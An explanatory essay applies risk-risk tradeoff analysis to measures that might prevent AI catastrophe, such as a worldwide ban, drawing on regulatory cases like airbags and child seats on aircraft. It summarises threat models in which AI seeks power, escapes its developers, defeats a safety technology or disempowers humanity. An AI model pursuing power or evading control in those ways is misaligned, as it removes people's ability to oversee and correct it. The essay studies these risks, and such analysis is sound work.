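# Risk-risk tradeoff analysis of measures and events that would block AI catastrophe

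## Routes to AI catastrophe and what would block them

Risk-risk tradeoff analysis judges a protective measure by its overall effect on risk, counting both the dangers it removes and those it adds. Regulators have long used it on ordinary hazards. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it covers measures and events that could prevent many possible disasters at once, such as a worldwide ban on the most capable systems or a reliable way of making such systems do what people intend. Either might also make some other disaster more likely. To find out whether the total risk goes up or down, an analyst first needs to understand how the disasters would come about.

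In this literature, "catastrophe" usually means permanent harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a lasting loss of humanity's influence over its own future. A route is a causal path from advanced AI to any of these outcomes. In misuse, someone uses an AI system to do harm, and the system may work exactly as its makers intended. In loss of control, the system pursues objectives its makers did not intend and people cannot stop it. Gradual disempowerment needs no single disaster, because people hand decisions over to AI systems bit by bit until they have no realistic way of taking them back. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a related slow route, in which smaller AI-induced harms weaken economic and political structures until some trigger causes a collapse.

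### Chains and alternatives

A model of AI risk is conjunctive if catastrophe requires that several conditions all hold, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a well-known example of each.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a conjunctive argument with six premises about the period to 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with very costly results; (5)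 the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity; and (6) this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all six are true is therefore the product of these numbers, which came to about 5 per cent in 2021, and adding another premise could not raise it.

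Kaj Sotala objected to resting the case for AI risk on a single chain of events. Critics rightly complain about how many details have to be right in a story where one research group builds one system that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), he argues that there are many ways for things to go wrong, ["any one of which could lead to disaster"](). His summary, *Some conceptual highlights*, lists the options in a table. An AI system might become dangerous by improving itself, or by being very good at one damaging thing, such as biological warfare or social manipulation. It might escape its developers, or they might release it for profit or out of misplaced confidence. It might also stay formally confined while giving a company advice that nobody dares to ignore. Each full scenario takes one entry from every row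 of the table, so it still requires a few conditions to hold together, but many different combinations would be enough for a catastrophe.

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what has to go right for humanity to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability or better. Some entries concern the state of the world, such as whether at least one leading organisation has enough time to build an AGI and align it, that is, make its aims fit human ones. Others concern the technical work, where researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Others concern the developers, who must tell real solutions from fake ones and keep the technology from leaking. The model is disjunctive because, if survival requires every item on the list, the failure of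 any one is enough for ruin. Soares puts the probability of ruin within present lifetimes above 90 per cent, not counting misuse. He calls the list a toy model and allows that some entries can stand in for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

An estimate with this structure, in which catastrophe follows if any one of several routes runs to completion, is a disjunctive estimate. The arithmetic is short. Suppose there are *n* routes, that each is sufficient for catastrophe, and that route *i* has probability pᵢ of running to completion within some fixed period. If the routes are independent, then

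P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

Each bracket is the chance of escaping one route, their product is the chance of escaping them all, and P is one minus that product. If there were four routes, each with a 10 per cent chance (a number invented for illustration), the chance of escaping all four would be 0.9⁴, or 65.6 per cent, and P would be 34.4 per cent. Adding the four chances would give 40 per cent, because addition double-counts futures in which two routes both run to the end. Such overlaps are easy to imagine. For example, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) points out that an AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power could later find a way to gain far more.

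Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that news about one route, such as a misuse disaster that nearly happened, should not change anyone's estimate of the others. Few people believe this about AI. Sienicki and Sienicki expect competition to weaken safeguards and careless organisations to widen access, so that one route makes another more likely, and they decline to combine their routes into a single number. Without independence, the same four invented figures could give any total from 10 per cent, if the routes always succeed in the same futures, to 40 per cent, if no two ever do.

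Soares concedes that the items on his list are correlated, chiefly through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. However long the list is, that chance cannot fall below the probability that he is wrong about competence. His argument therefore depends mostly on his low opinion of human institutions and rather little on the number of routes.

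Real models tend to mix the two forms. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how smaller failures combine into a large one. Six conditions near the top must all hold for a catastrophe to occur, including that someone builds a self-improving AI, that containment fails, and that humans fail to give the AI safe goals. Lower down, the tree branches into alternatives. For instance, humans can fail to give the AI safe goals because nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the code contains an error, or an adversary interferes. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the tree because they judged many of the parameters too uncertain.

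### Two senses of "defeater"

In philosophy, a defeater is a consideration that takes away someone's reason for believing something. It may be evidence for the opposite conclusion, or it may only show that the original grounds were poor. A person who finds a bad premise in an argument for AI catastrophe has a defeater of the second kind.

Comparing the risks requires using "defeater" in a causal sense, to mean a fact, event or measure that, if it holds, blocks one or more routes to catastrophe. Reliable alignment would be a defeater. So would an undiscovered scientific barrier that keeps AI from ever becoming very powerful, although nobody would have chosen or implemented it.

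The two senses differ in Carlsmith's own work, where defeating the argument for catastrophe would not close every route to it. He warns that his estimate is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises are false. His second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build the dangerous systems. If a critic proved that the incentives will be weak, Carlsmith's argument as stated would fail, and the danger would perhaps be much smaller than he supposed. But somebody might still build such a system out of scientific curiosity, which is Carlsmith's own example.

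Scoring a defeater means comparing what happens if it holds with what happens if it does not. An objection to an argument does not allow this comparison. If the objection is sound, it was sound all along, and it lowers the estimated risk equally with or without a ban. It also has no side effects, such as putting inspectors into data centres. Only something that changes what happens, or that could have been otherwise, can remove one risk and add another.

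Defeaters also differ in how much they block, which matters a great deal for a disjunctive estimate. Removing route *j* from the formula lowers P by pⱼ multiplied by the chance of avoiding all the other routes. In the invented case of four routes at 10 per cent each, a perfect safeguard against one route lowers P from 34.4 to 27.1 per cent. With ten such routes, the same safeguard lowers P only from 65.1 to 61.3 per cent. Closing one route helps less when there are more routes, because catastrophe is more likely to happen by another route anyway. This is why people who hold strongly disjunctive views are often unimpressed by particular safety measures.

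A common-mode defeater blocks all or most of the routes at once. The name adapts an engineering term, common-mode failure, for a fault that knocks out several protections together. Such defeaters exist because disjunctive estimates usually hide a shared condition. Misuse of advanced AI, loss of control over it and gradual disempowerment by it all require that someone builds it. If *a* is the probability that someone does, and each pᵢ is now conditional on that, the estimate becomes

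P = a × [1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)].

Anything that lowers *a* lowers P. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that *a* would otherwise be 1 and that a ban has a 50 per cent chance of holding. If the ban's success is independent of how dangerous the routes are, it cuts P from 34.4 to 17.2 per cent. Closing two of the four routes with certainty would cut P only to 19 per cent.

Barrett and Baum's fault tree has the same property, since removing any one of the six upper conditions cuts off every path below. But their tree covers only takeover by a superintelligence, and a defeater that blocks every route in one model may not block routes the model omits. Reliable alignment, for example, would prevent most versions of loss of control but do little to stop a terrorist with an obedient AI. The degree to which a defeater is common-mode therefore depends on which routes the analyst has listed.

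Writers on both sides already discuss such defeaters, though they don't use the term. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive, including a ban on AI research. Soares identifies only one thing that would defeat his own argument, which is humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

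### The ban and its inspectors

Suppose that governments agree to a worldwide ban on training AI systems above some level of capability. Chips are easy to hide and the rewards for cheating are large, so the governments give an international body the power to inspect data centres, track hardware sales and read the communications of anyone with the skills to break the ban. If the ban works, loss of control over frontier systems becomes very unlikely, and misuse of future systems and the slow handover of decisions to them become less likely. But the ban also creates a surveillance system of unprecedented reach, and whoever captures it might use it to make a repressive government permanent. Permanent repression is then an opened route, meaning a route to catastrophe that exists or becomes more likely because of the defeater, in this case the ban.

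No published forecast gives probabilities for this case. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) makes the general point that a measure against one bad scenario may amplify another, and that the tension is sharpest between control and distribution. People who fear misuse have reason to restrict advanced models to governments and trusted parties, while those who fear that a few people will seize power have reason to spread access widely and make government more transparent. Barak favours narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. His informal essay shows that the tradeoff exists but doesn't estimate its size, so someone who thinks loss of control is very likely could accept everything he says about concentrated power and still want the ban.

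To score the ban, an analyst has to deal with netting, correlation and irreversibility. Netting means subtracting the risk the ban adds from the risk it removes, in a common unit. This is easy to get wrong even in a simple case like this one, because there would be some repression without a ban too. Barak lists the use of AI to turn democracies into authoritarian states among the things that could go badly anyway, and a ban on advanced AI might make that harder. The added risk is therefore the repression the ban causes minus the repression it prevents. The result also depends on what counts as catastrophe, since an analyst who counts only extinction will give almost no weight to the repression the ban could cause.

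The same accident can increase both the benefit of a ban and its side effects. Carlsmith thinks large-scale bans that would otherwise seem out of the question could become possible after frightening, high-profile failures. By then, the original routes to catastrophe have probably turned out worse than expected, so there is more risk for a ban to remove. But frightened people may also accept surveillance that they would refuse at any other time. An analyst who averages the benefit and the side effects separately over all possible futures, then subtracts one from the other, can get the wrong answer for the futures in which anyone would adopt the ban.

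Irreversibility is the hardest of these to include in a calculation. Governments can repeal a mistaken ban if the people who want to repeal it still have the power to do so, but a regime with total surveillance may be able to keep them from ever having that power. The original routes to catastrophe can also cause permanent harm, so permanence on one side does not settle the comparison. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible, and that anyone who claims a loss is irreversible must explain why every realistic path to recovery would stay closed. They add that a measure may mainly prevent disasters from which people could have recovered. Total risk then falls, but the catastrophes that still happen are, on average, harder to undo.

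## How regulators compare the risks a measure removes and adds

When a government bans a pesticide, farmers may switch to something worse. Regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, with hazards far smaller than an AI catastrophe and much easier to quantify. Most of their vocabulary for it comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995). The target risk is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is a chance of harm that results from the attempt to reduce it.

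*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) argues that regulators should think about side effects as good doctors do. Doctors call an injury "iatrogenic" if the treatment caused it. They could prescribe almost nothing if they refused to do any harm at all, but they would kill patients if they ignored side effects, so the sensible aim is to do as much good as possible on balance.

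### Four kinds of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new risk is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of their book, sets out the four resulting categories.

A risk offset occurs when a measure removes one risk but adds another of the same kind for the same people. Sunstein's *Health-Health Tradeoffs* (1996) gives the example of a rule against some of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which may lead industry to use others that also damage it. In a risk substitution, the same people face a different kind of risk. A city that puts less chlorine in its drinking water lowers its residents' risk of cancer but raises their risk of catching a disease from the water. Susan Putnam and Wiener analyzed this case for the book and concluded that the extra disease would probably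 far outweigh any benefit.

A risk transfer moves the same danger to other people, as when a well-organised town keeps out a waste incinerator and a town with less political influence gets it. A risk transformation changes both the danger and the people exposed to it. For instance, cleaning up a toxic waste site protects the neighbours from cancer but exposes the clean-up crew to industrial accidents.

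In the clean-up case, Wiener cautions that the crew would have run some risk of injury in other jobs, so only the increase over that risk counts against the clean-up. This caution holds for all four types. The repression blamed on the imagined AI ban needed the same correction.

The boundaries between the types are blurry because, as Sunstein points out, people can describe a risk's domain in many ways. The AI ban looks like a substitution, since everyone is exposed both to runaway AI and to a permanent surveillance state. But a surveillance state benefits some people, and someone who expects to escape its worst effects might call the ban a transformation. Asking who bears the new risk matters more than choosing a label. Transfers and transformations are the easiest types to miss, because the regulator may never hear from the people they harm.

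### Weighing unlike risks

A countervailing risk is usually easier to find than to weigh. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener 2020) lists seven attributes on which risks can differ: probability, severity, the population exposed, uncertainty, type of impact, timing and distributional equity.

In the chlorine case, an analyst would ask how likely residents are to get cancer or an infection, how bad each illness is, how many people drink the water, and how good the evidence is for each effect. The illnesses also differ in type and timing. An infection appears within days or weeks, while a cancer may take decades. Equity is about who is harmed, for example whether the infections would mostly strike people who are already frail.

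Sometimes one risk is so much larger than the other that these distinctions hardly matter. Paul Anderson and Wiener found that the cancer risk from toxic chemicals in fish is, in most circumstances, minute beside the reduction in heart disease from eating fish in place of fattier food. When the risks are closer in size, the list of attributes shows what people disagree about. It does not supply a rate of exchange between, say, a death now and a death in thirty years, and Wiener calls the whole process "an exercise in judgment".

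Sunstein goes further and proposes something close to a rule. As a first approximation, he wants agencies to minimise total expected harm, which is the sum of each harm multiplied by its probability. He wants Congress to write this into law and courts to strike down regulations that raise the total. But he qualifies the rule because people also care whether a risk is involuntary, especially dreaded, unfairly distributed, potentially catastrophic or left to future generations. He thinks many of these concerns survive reflection, so officials should not dismiss them as mistakes. Two people who agree on every probability in the AI ban case could therefore still disagree about whether to adopt the ban.

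Agencies differ widely in how large a risk they will accept. One agency may have to act on a cancer risk that another considers negligible. If the first agency's rule shifts people toward risks that the second regulates, total risk can rise even if both agencies follow their instructions correctly.

Sunstein also discusses a much broader side effect, under the heading "richer is safer". Regulation costs money and poorer people tend to die younger, so an expensive rule might kill people by making them poorer. Stephen Williams, a federal appeals judge, used this reasoning in a case on workplace safety. If spending a certain number of millions of dollars causes one death through lost income, a rule that spends more than that per life saved causes more deaths than it prevents.

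The argument is controversial. Poverty makes people ill, but illness also makes people poor, so a correlation between income and death rates is weak evidence that lost income causes deaths, although some of the studies that Sunstein tabulates do control for earlier disability. Wiener keeps these income effects separate from countervailing risks proper, which seems wise, because almost any expensive measure has them and counting them means assessing everything the measure costs. Income effects could matter a good deal in deciding whether an AI ban is worthwhile, but they are unlikely to have much effect on whether it lowers the chance of catastrophe unless the losses are large enough to destabilise whole societies.

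### Airbags and risk-superior moves

First-generation airbags protected adults but sometimes killed children. Wiener's 1998 article reports that, by the US government's count up to 1997, driver-side airbags had saved about 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about one child for every five people saved.

Driver and passenger airbags each prevent more deaths than they cause, so a regulator who compared them only with having no airbag would keep both. Graham and Wiener want regulators to look for a third option, and they use a diagram to explain why one may exist. One axis shows protection against the target risk, here adults dying in crashes, and the other shows protection against the countervailing risk, here airbags killing children. A curve, the risk protection frontier, marks the best combinations that present technology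 allows. Making airbags less powerful, or disconnecting them, is a move along the curve, because fewer children die but fewer adults survive.

A risk-superior move lowers both the target risk and the countervailing risk, which shifts the whole curve outwards on the diagram. Wiener's example in 1998 was a "smart" airbag that would save more adults and kill fewer children than the existing design. By 2020 he could describe a fuller solution, in which children had to ride in the back seat and newer airbags adjusted to the occupant. Moving children to the back seat needed no new technology, but regulators had been treating the airbag's design as the only thing they could change.

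Such a move may not exist, and finding one may take years. The airbag was also an easier case, because the deaths were visible and came one at a time, so engineers could learn from them. Wiener doubts that regulators can learn this way about risks that could end civilisation. They would get no second attempt, so he thinks the case for precautions is strongest for these risks. He adds that the precautions themselves may create catastrophic risks, which analysts still have to weigh.

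### Child seats on aircraft

US rules have long allowed a child under two to fly on an adult's lap. No adult is strong enough to hold on to a child in a crash, so the American Academy of Pediatrics and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, wanted a rule requiring child seats for all small children. But a child seat needs its own aircraft seat, so families would usually have to buy another ticket. Some would drive instead, which is much more dangerous.

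Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes*, calculated how many families would have to switch from flying to driving before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented.

They began with the lives it would save:

- Children under two boarded US airliners about 6.5 million times a year. At the average death rate of 27.7 per 100 million boardings, that would mean about 1.8 deaths a year.
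- Only 30 per cent of deaths happened in crashes that anyone survived, and the study assumed that child seats help only in those. That leaves 0.54 deaths.
- In such a crash, the authors assumed that a child in a seat has half the average passenger's risk of dying, which gives 0.27 deaths a year. They gave a child on a lap 2.5 times the risk of a child in a seat, or about 0.68 deaths.

The difference is about 0.4 deaths a year, or two children every five years.

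To estimate road deaths, they assumed that a family would drive an extra 300 miles for each boarding it gave up. They took the average rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles and multiplied it by 0.3, because sober parents aged about thirty on good roads are safer than average drivers, and by 1.5, because a family car holds more people than most. This gives about two road deaths per million boardings given up.

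The break-even rate follows from these inputs. If every one of these families drove, about 13 more people a year would die on the roads. About five fewer would die in the air, since families who drive cannot die in a plane crash, so the net loss would be about eight. Let *s* be the share of families who switch, *D* the net loss if they all did, and *B* the number of children the seats would save if nobody did. Then

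change in deaths per year = *s* × *D* − *B*,

which is zero when *s* = *B*/*D* = 0.4/8, or about 5 per cent. The authors' own full calculation gives 5.4 per cent. If more than about one family in twenty takes the car, a rule meant to save children raises the number of deaths.

In their sensitivity tests, the break-even rate rises to about 13 per cent with 200 extra miles per boarding instead of 300, and falls to about 1 per cent if the parents drive no more safely than the average motorist. They thought the rate unlikely to exceed 15 per cent on any reasonable assumptions.

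They did not estimate how many families would switch to driving, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which would have had to issue the rule, did. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) calculated that the extra ticket would raise the cost of an average family's trip by 45 per cent and that about 14 per cent of families would drive instead. It projected 72 more deaths over ten years from a rule that might save one child.

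Both studies find that the rule would cause more deaths than it prevents, but by very different margins. On the FAA's figures, the break-even rate is only about 0.2 per cent, or one family in 500. The rate is low because flying had become so safe by 2011 that child seats could prevent very few deaths, and because the agency assumed longer drives and a higher death rate on the road than Newman and colleagues did. The FAA could reasonably say that the rule would still fail if its estimate of the extra deaths were five times too high. On Newman and colleagues' inputs, a switching rate of 14 per cent is well above the central estimate of the break-even rate but close to the top of its range.

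The switching rate is the weakest number. The FAA assumed that a third of families would drive instead of fly on trips under 500 miles, falling to 5 per cent on trips of 1,000 miles or more, and admitted that nobody had established how readily travellers switch.

The NTSB's staff distrusted this sort of modelling altogether. The NTSB's *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004) examined three periods when Americans actually flew less: during the air traffic controllers' strike of 1981, during the Gulf War of 1991 and after the attacks of September 2001. Road deaths fell in 1981 and 1991. Between 2000 and 2002, airline boardings dropped by 8.3 per cent, yet motor vehicle deaths among children under five fell from 539 to 472.

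Real behaviour is a better guide than an assumed percentage, but this test could not have detected the disputed effect. The FAA's forecast amounts to about seven extra deaths a year, in a country where tens of thousands of people die on the roads. Children's deaths were also falling for other reasons, and the staff gave much of the credit to child seats in cars. To refute the FAA, they would have needed to show that deaths were no higher than if people had kept flying, which comparing one year with another does not show. Their other complaint is stronger, because fatal airline crashes are so rare that any forecast of lives saved in the air depends on a handful of accidents.

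The staff also made an argument about fairness, which can't be settled by calculating a break-even rate. Airlines make passengers stow a bag during take-off and landing but let them hold a baby of the same weight. The staff thought leaving infants unprotected was no more defensible than exempting passengers over 80 from seat belts.

A risk-superior move may have been possible here too. Newman and colleagues mention that the FAA had modelled letting families reserve the adjacent seat for a child whenever the flight had room, and had found this far better than a mandate. The child is protected, and no family chooses to drive because of the price of an extra ticket. But this works only when planes have empty seats. The NTSB's staff put the average US flight in 2003 at 73 per cent full, and by 2011 the FAA's figure was 83 per cent.

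A measure can reduce overall risk and still be a poor use of money. Newman and colleagues calculated that a $200 ticket for each child would cost about $1.3 billion per life saved, even if no family switched to driving.

### What US guidance requires

A 1993 executive order requires US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of the available options, "including the alternative of not regulating". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major rules for the president, tells agencies how to do this in Circular A-4. Wiener's 2020 essay points out that the 2003 version has a section on side effects that expressly requires agencies to assess the full impact of a rule. It uses the terms "ancillary benefits" and "countervailing risks". An ancillary benefit is a reduction in another risk that the measure was not aimed at.

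OMB replaced the circular in November 2023. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) report in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the new version merged the two terms into "additional benefits and costs". In *Circular A-4* (2023), OMB told agencies to give priority to side effects that are "important enough to potentially change the rank ordering of the main alternatives". It said minor effects may not need formal analysis, but warned agencies against treating an effect as minor just because they could not quantify it. It added that "low-probability but high-impact effects may be important to assess". Agencies were to describe plausible scenarios and the evidence for each when ignorance or scientific disagreement left them without a defensible probability distribution.

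The ranking test also makes sense for AI. An analyst studying a ban needs to trace only the effects that could make it worse than its alternatives. The sentence about unlikely but enormous effects also applies well to a lasting dictatorship.

The 2023 version took effect for proposed rules in March 2024, but OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, welcomed parts of the revision but thought that others would tilt analyses towards the policies of the administration that wrote it. Dudley once ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the OMB office that reviews regulations. Among other things, she objected to the removal of a sentence from the 2003 text warning that "government actions can be unintentionally harmful". The dispute concerned matters such as discount rates and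 whether to regulate at all. Both versions include a duty to consider good and bad side effects, though under different names.

### Does the method count only the harm?

Many environmentalists never trusted this kind of analysis. Esty, who favoured it, reported in 1996 that some of them saw it as a back door to deregulation. Two legal scholars, Rascoff and Revesz (2002), developed this suspicion most fully in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*. They argue that analysts using the method look for a rule's harmful side effects and ignore the helpful ones, so the results consistently lean against regulation.

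Rascoff and Revesz give examples of beneficial side effects that analysts can overlook. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts were meant to reduce air pollution, but they also greatly reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Policies to cut greenhouse gases are also likely to reduce ordinary air pollution. Rascoff and Revesz see no convincing reason why beneficial side effects should be rarer than harmful ones. An analyst who counts only the harmful ones will therefore reject some rules that make people safer overall.

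Rascoff and Revesz also describe an institutional bias against ancillary benefits. Agencies tend to ignore both harmful and beneficial side effects, which Graham and Wiener had attributed largely to narrow mandates. When OIRA and the courts then review the rule, Rascoff and Revesz argue, they are more receptive to claims about harmful side effects than about beneficial ones. They recommend that agencies analyse ancillary benefits from the start, as carefully as countervailing risks.

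Wiener replies in the 2020 essay that the method always required both. He cites passages at the beginning and end of the 1995 book's opening chapter, and says that later writers, including Revesz, only developed the point in more detail.

This is convincing as a principle, because the stated objective was to reduce overall risk, which requires counting the helpful side effects. Wiener also wrote in 1998 that the previous three decades of regulation had almost certainly helped more than they had hurt, and he warned that some of the tradeoffs people complain about were "no doubt exaggerated".

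The details of the method support Rascoff and Revesz's criticism that it treats countervailing risks and ancillary benefits unequally. All four types in the typology are harms, and there is no matching set for benefits. Esty's summary of the book's chapter on fuel economy standards includes only harmful side effects: people drive more, keep old cars longer and buy smaller cars that protect them less in a crash. Under Wiener's 1998 formula, regulators should maximise the reduction in the target risk minus the increase in countervailing risks, with no term for ancillary benefits. Rascoff and Revesz also respond to Graham and Wiener's argument, based on political incentives, for paying less attention to such benefits. Graham and Wiener would not have needed that argument if the book had treated both kinds of side effect alike.

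In 2002, Rascoff and Revesz noted with some concern that Graham had just taken charge of OIRA, and they doubted that OMB's reviews would change. The next year, OMB told agencies to consider ancillary benefits and countervailing risks together, the approach Wiener favored. Agencies may not follow this requirement, and Wiener concedes that regulators still tend to look at one risk at a time. Finding out which kind of side effect analysts miss more often would take a count across a large sample of rules rather than lists of examples.

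The child-seat studies are a small example of this lopsidedness. The FAA's update counts extra deaths and injuries on the road in detail, but gives no figure for injuries that child seats would prevent in turbulence, or for passengers whom a loose child might hit in a crash. Newman and colleagues also leave these out, but they say so. They explain that the omission is unlikely to change the answer because on the road serious injuries are about 80 times as common as deaths, while in the air they are rarer than deaths.

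Benefits left out of an analysis of an AI ban would be harder to dismiss, because the ban might prevent enough repression to reverse the result.

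## What counts as a route opened by a defeater

A worldwide ban on advanced AI would have many consequences, most of which would not affect whether humanity survives. A defeater such as the ban opens a particular route to catastrophe if pursuing the defeater makes that route more likely to run to completion than it is at the baseline, meaning what would happen without the defeater. If the probability of completion is q₀ at the baseline and q₁ when people pursue the defeater, the amount to count against the defeater is q₁ − q₀.

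Both figures should be conditional on no other catastrophe coming first. Otherwise every successful defeater would seem to open routes. If a ban saves humanity from a runaway AI in 2040, people will still be alive to destroy themselves in a nuclear war in 2060, but the ban has not made the war itself more likely.

### Four things that are not opened routes

A ban on training new systems does not affect existing models. If terrorists use an existing model to design a pathogen, and would have been equally likely to do so without the ban, the ban has failed to block a route but has not opened one. This danger is part of the residual risk, which is the probability of catastrophe by the original routes once the defeater has had its effect.

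A defeater may also delay a route without closing it. Suppose the ban collapses after fifty years and somebody then builds the system it prohibited. Carlsmith's estimate runs only to 2070, so on his timescale the ban has worked. Cappelen and colleagues' *AI Survival Stories* concerns humanity's survival over a few thousand years, and on that timescale a fifty-year delay matters little unless people use it to make AI safer.

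A defeater that delays a route to catastrophe counts as opening one only if the delay makes the route more dangerous. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred worry that bans on deploying AI could do this. Investors could keep funding research while they wait for a ban to end, then release very capable systems all at once, whereas without the ban they would have tested each generation in ordinary use. The extra danger from the sudden release counts against the ban, but the danger those systems would have posed anyway does not.

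Some harms from a ban are not catastrophic. A ban can deprive people of medicines, much as regulation can reduce their income. Such losses may be a good reason to oppose the ban, but they seldom affect the chance of catastrophe.

Finally, some dangers would have arisen anyway. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj warns against giving anyone severe powers over computing at a time of "rapid democratic backsliding". The backsliding is part of the baseline, so the analysis should count against the ban only the added chance that a leader who would eventually have lost power uses the ban's machinery to keep it for good.

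### Discovering a defeater and bringing one about

For any defeater D, there are two probabilities that people easily confuse:

P(catastrophe given D)

P(catastrophe if people bring D about)

P(catastrophe given D) is the right number for someone who has just learned that D holds. It averages over all the futures in which D holds, however D came about. Someone deciding whether to pursue D needs P(catastrophe if people bring D about), which includes the consequences of whatever they have to do to achieve D.

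People can discover but not impose a scientific limit on AI, which Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau, so good evidence of one would lower the estimated probability of catastrophe without any enforcement. Governments have to enforce a ban, however, and that enforcement opens routes.

The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments are cooperative in half of all possible futures and hostile in the other half. A ban comes about in 90 per cent of the cooperative futures, where light inspection is enough and the remaining chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent. It comes about in only 10 per cent of the hostile futures, where it needs harsh enforcement and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. Nine in ten of the futures with a ban are then cooperative, so P(catastrophe given D) is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20, or 5.6 per cent. But if a campaigner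 gets a ban adopted without knowing which kind of future this is, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20, or 12 per cent.

The opposite error can also occur, making a ban look worse than it is. If bans come mainly after frightening failures, as Carlsmith's remarks suggest, futures with a ban will be worse than average for reasons the ban didn't cause.

"Bringing about a ban" also covers very different actions. Cappelen and colleagues consider bans that range from limiting anything stronger than present systems to outlawing programming languages, enforced through a treaty, chip monitoring, or a taboo like the one on human cloning. In one of their stories, the people in power ban AI because it threatens a status quo that favours them. In another, supporters of a ban fake an accident. These bans might block the same routes, but their risks of repression would differ, so an analyst has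 to specify how D comes about before estimating anything.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom conditional on a strategy may be more useful for choosing a strategy than the overall probability. They are right, as long as "conditional on" means "if people adopt it".

### Attempts that fail

Some side effects appear only if a defeater works. A ban that stops powerful AI also stops whatever help such AI would have given against pandemics. Other side effects begin with the attempt. Inspectors authorized to read private messages have that power even if they miss a hidden laboratory. To tell the two kinds apart, an analyst can ask whether the side effect would still occur if the attempt failed. The distinction matters because a failed attempt can cause all the harm that comes from trying while removing little or none of the target risk.

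*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) describes a scenario in which a failed attempt at a ban does harm. An accident frightens people into seeking a ban, and AI research loses its funding. A powerful AI still emerges, but more slowly and mostly through AI systems improving themselves. Because research has stalled, the methods for controlling AI are out of date, and people are less able to detect and disable a dangerous system than if nobody had tried for a ban.

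Here one defeater has weakened another, which qualifies as opening a route. Loss of control was already possible at the baseline, but pursuing a ban made it more likely, so the increase counts against the ban.

Models of AI risk can easily omit this effect. Cappelen and colleagues treat a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight as four layers of protection, and multiply the chances that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the probability of doom is 6.25 per cent. Grossi accepts the multiplication. But the chance that oversight fails depends on whether people first tried for a ban, and a model that records only whether the ban succeeded cannot capture this dependence.

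The evidence for Grossi's story is thin. He compares it to nuclear power, where accidents led to cuts in research and so arguably left the world with older and less safe reactors. The story also requires work on controlling AI to stop along with the rest of AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred, who hope that labour movements will win a ban, think workers' fear of AI might stigmatise alignment research too, or the movement might let that research continue while AI's capabilities stay frozen. If it continued, even a ban that eventually failed could leave people better prepared than they would have been without one. Grossi also makes an even more speculative suggestion, that a powerful AI might learn from historical records that humans had tried to prevent its existence, and so treat them as a threat.

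Sterri and Skjelbred's own strategy would do a lot of harm before anyone knew whether it had worked. They suggest letting AI put people out of work quickly, and perhaps speeding this up, so that angry workers will demand a ban. They concede that mass unemployment could increase the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities, provoke an authoritarian backlash and raise tensions between states. All of this could happen without leading to a ban. In *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that AI is harder to get rid of the more widely an economy uses it, so fast automation might make a ban less likely.

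### The Crucial Scenario

Preventing a small disaster can open a route if the disaster would have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with their Crucial Scenario. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system that would otherwise have destroyed a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes in AI development. By 2040, AI companies have built a system that can get past the 2030 technology, and it destroys humanity.

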